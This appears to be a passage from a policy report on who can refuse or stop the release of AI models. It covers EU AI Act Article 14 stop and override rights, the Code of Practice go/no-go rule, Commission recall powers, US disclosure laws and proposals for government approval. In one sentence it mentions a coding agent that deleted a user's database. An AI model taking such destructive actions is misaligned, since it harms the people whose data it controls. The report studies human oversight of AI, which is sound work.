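The experiments also mostly measure whether people notice a problem, which is only part of refusing. Thiokol's engineers noticed the danger to Challenger and said so, but their managers gave way to a customer. In EduPanel, experts who recognised an error in the AI's rating often left their own rating unchanged, a milder case of noticing a problem without acting on it. The Joint Research Centre's experiments come closest to testing loyalty to an employer, but the professionals in them were not risking their jobs to stop a release.

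An AI developer could test its own committee with drills in which the committee reviews a safety case containing a planted flaw, to see whether it refuses. Estimating the committee's success rate precisely would take many drills. If a committee caught the flaw in 16 of 20 drills, its true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and at four drills a year those 20 would take five years. Several developers could run the same drills and pool the results to learn sooner how often such committees refuse. However, the committees would not be facing a real launch date, so the drills would probably overstate how readily they refuse.

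## What laws require: approval, refusal and the power to stop an AI system

Human reviewers miss a lot, and they can refuse only if someone gives them the power to. At AI developers, that power has so far come mainly from company policies. EU law includes a right to override and stop some AI systems, but it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. US states have focused on requiring developers to publish their safety plans. Neither the EU nor the United States requires government approval before a company releases a new general-purpose model.

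### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some systems used in critical infrastructure and medical devices. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, sets a general rule that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider, which makes the system, must build in the oversight measures, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both.

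The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

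Clause (b) is weak protection by itself, because simply telling people to check the computer did not help in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

Clause (d) lets the overseer refuse, and clause (e) lets the overseer stop the system. The words "safe state" matter because stopping a machine can itself do damage. If a system runs the pumps at a waterworks, cutting its power might leave a valve open. The provider therefore has to work out in advance what the system will do when somebody stops it.

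Only the fifth paragraph of Article 14 explicitly requires human approval. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If either refuses or never answers, the deployer can't act, which is a sound default. If each person wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 4% would get past both. But two people studying the same blurred image will share many mistakes.

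The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to someone's arrest or deportation, yet this large exception leaves only the general duties in the fourth paragraph.

### Irreversible outputs

For all other high-risk systems, Article 14 does not expressly require human approval before each irreversible act. The lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło argues in *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, that clause (d) comes close to requiring it. If nobody can reverse or override an output, an overseer can refuse it only by not using the system in that case, which means seeing each case before the output takes effect.

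Wojdyło's example is a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it catches cheating. A student who is removed can't sit the exam again, so he thinks the overseer must see each case before the removal and have enough time to examine it. That could take a lot of staff. If the system flagged 2% of 3,000 students, one person spending three minutes on each case would need three hours.

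Wojdyło rejects a stricter reading, under which every high-risk system must produce reversible outputs, because it would ban many useful systems. He acknowledges that his own reading is one of several possible. A deployer could argue that checking every case is not "proportionate" when a system makes thousands of decisions an hour. Wojdyło would answer that the provider should change the system to suit the law, even if that makes it slower.

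Even on his reading, Article 14 gives the overseer a chance to refuse but doesn't require the overseer's approval. If the overseer is busy and the exam system's decision takes effect after a minute, the student can be removed without anyone having approved it. A safer design would leave the student in the room until a person confirmed the removal, and Article 14 allows providers to build it that way.

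The act also puts clearer duties on providers than on deployers. In Principle notes that providers must make oversight possible, but no provision clearly requires deployers to carry it out. Wojdyło infers that duty from the requirements that deployers follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Formal authority may not be enough, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed.

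None of this applies yet, because recent amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 14 also covers systems, not the models inside them, so it doesn't affect whether a developer may train or release a model. An ordinary coding agent like the one that deleted Lemkin's database would also normally fall outside the high-risk category.

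### The proceed-or-not rule in the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as those from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. In a table of company policies, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes the code's Measure 4.2 as a rule for "go/no-go decisions".

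Before making that decision, a developer that has signed the code must set the criteria for it. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires measurable tiers of model capability for each main risk. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The developer must also justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a sample tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it succeeds half of the time at problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer would need strong protection against theft of the weights before building such a model, and would have to check customers' identities before giving them access to its advanced cyber abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough.

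The developer then has to add a safety margin to allow for the model improving after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around the safeguards. A developer that considered a model dangerous once it could solve eight-hour problems might set its limit at four hours. If the length of problem that models can solve doubles every four months, that margin covers four months of progress. The margin can also be miscalculated, as Thiokol's was for the shuttle's O-rings.

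A signatory may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, then before going ahead it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment.

The code sets no limit on the number of attempts. An assessment with a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model would have about a 34% chance of doing so within four attempts, if the new safeguards made no real difference and the errors were independent. A reviewer should ask what has changed since the last failure as well as whether the model now passes.

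The company also chooses its own level of acceptable risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges this weakness but argues that companies can't adjust their tolerance just before a release, because they have to define it beforehand. This requirement is better than having no criteria, but the code gives companies until two weeks before a model goes on the market to finalise the framework, and they may revise it as long as they record how and why.

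The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, does not approve the decision. The developer must give it a report by the time of release, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats this requirement. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and receive the full one up to 15 working days, or three weeks, after the model's public release. The public may never read the report, since CSET points out that companies have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances.

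Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still obey the act, but it can choose another way to show compliance.

### The Commission's power to restrict a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission itself may request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict its model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. *Article 101* allows a fine for ignoring such a request of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

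For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. But the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, so a company whose revenue had tripled since then would risk only 1% of its current revenue. A developer could respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and could challenge the fine in court.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. It had started with milder steps in late August, when its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some about security, outside evaluations and monitoring.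 *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates the requests to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

This power to refuse is stronger than any inside the companies, because no chief executive can overrule or dismiss the Commission. But as with the FAA and SpaceX, the developer decides when to release the model, and the Commission has to find a reason to object. Withdrawing a hosted model can at least prevent further harm. Recalling published weights would remove them from the original download page but leave existing copies in circulation.

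The Commission is also under political pressure. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A recall of a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. In 2025, the people who drafted the safety chapter also warned that the AI Office needed far more technical staff, and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people.

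### American laws that require disclosure

Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies have a role in checking the developers' claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the law aims to produce better evidence for later laws. That aim is reasonable when regulators know much less than developers, but receiving evidence of danger under SB 53 does not give the state the power to block the model.

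The report describes later laws in New York and Illinois as similar frameworks. Comparing who can refuse under each law shows that they change little about the decision to release a model.

| Instrument | Main duty | Who can say no to a release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar to California's | The developer |
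| Illinois' SB 315 | Similar to California's | The developer |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and outside audit | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The developer |
| Article 93 of the EU's AI Act | Obey a request to restrict or withdraw a model | The European Commission, usually after release |

The White House Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An auditor can discover that a company has ignored its own rules, and a board committee can ask the chief executive to explain. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could still release a model after a bad audit.

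Disclosure can still make a refusal more likely. Exceeding a published limit will embarrass a company, and California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, and the fine also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since vague promises are harder to break.

### How twelve developers' frameworks scored

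Many frameworks were already vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published policies of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A developer that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

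The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median was 20%, but combining the best existing practices would have produced 75%. Developers could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues often couldn't tell who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured their risk against competitors', which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

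These scores are based on written policies, so a company might have a good reviewer whom its policy never mentions, or an impressive policy that everyone ignores. The grading also involved judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. Developers have since revised their policies; Anthropic, for example, dropped its general pledge. Anthropic scored 75% for its risk executive, the best result, but its policy does not stop the chief executive from replacing that person.

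The study therefore suggests that, under laws like SB 53, a regulator can't easily enforce a framework that doesn't specify what the company will do, when, or on whose authority. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. A legislature could fix part of this without creating an approval agency, by requiring each framework to name the person who can refuse a release and say when they must do so.

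### What federal agencies can do before a release

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary, so developers can choose whether to submit a model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing.

The government nevertheless effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 by issuing an export-control directive. Sexton's account is less favourable than the one in AI Futures Notes. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe.

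Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, the same way. He suspects that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon influenced them. The officials had not received a similar warning about GPT-5.5, so the comparison doesn't prove bias. But outsiders can't rule out bias when a government publishes neither its criteria nor its reasons.

There was no general approval requirement when Sexton wrote in August, or in late November, when Amodei proposed a law that would let regulators block training or internal use. Federal agencies could therefore test a model if its developer agreed, or use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as export controls.

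### Should governments have to approve new models?

Sexton wants a mandatory review of AI models before release, with any model that fails kept off the market. He points out that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Developers could no longer opt out of testing, and all would face the same review.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, made a similar proposal in a British newspaper interview in November. Libnanews reports that he wants an independent international authority modelled on drug control. Companies would have to give it evidence comparing a model's expected benefits with its possible harms. The proposal would place the burden of proof on companies, as American drug law does on manufacturers, and require explicit approval, which Congress added to that law in 1962. An international body could also stop a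 company from getting around a refusal by releasing the model from another country, but only if the countries with leading developers joined.

Delay is the most obvious objection. Sexton concedes that developers release new models every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years. In June 2026 the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. If a model stays ahead of its successors for six months, users would lose a third of that time to a two-month review. For some, the delay would be more than an inconvenience, since a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems before criminals attack them. To address this, Sexton proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, which would preserve much of that benefit.

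He also wants any decision to block a model to be temporary and as reversible as possible. This would limit the damage from a mistaken refusal, but if a block expired when officials failed to renew it, inaction would amount to approval, as it did for new drugs before 1962. When the block's term ends, officials should have to make a new decision, and the model should stay off the market until they do.

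A more serious objection is that an approval law would concentrate power. A government that can block any model can threaten a company over matters unrelated to safety, or protect a favoured company from competition. Sexton replies that the White House already has this power in practice, as the Fable directive showed. He is right that politics has entered these decisions even without an approval law. But mandatory review of every major release would give officials far more opportunities to misuse the power than occasional emergency orders do. Published criteria and written reasons would make misuse easier to challenge, though classified evidence might have to stay secret.

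One alternative is to license private auditors, which American bills call independent verification organisations. They might work faster than an agency and resist political pressure better, but the developers they audit would pay them, so an auditor that refused approval too often could lose customers. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning auditors to companies and setting the auditors' fees.

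The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would give an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk 72 hours to report it to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, even during development. However, Sexton points out that the bill does not require anyone to decide before a release whether it should go ahead. If the auditor missed the danger or the secretary did nothing, the developer could proceed.

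The president can also dismiss the secretary at will, and CAISI is part of the secretary's department. Both could refuse a developer but are poorly placed to refuse a president who wants a model released. The White House could therefore press them to block a safe model from a company it dislikes or clear a dangerous one from a company it favours. Congress could reduce both risks by giving the decision to officials with fixed terms whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct, if the courts allowed it.
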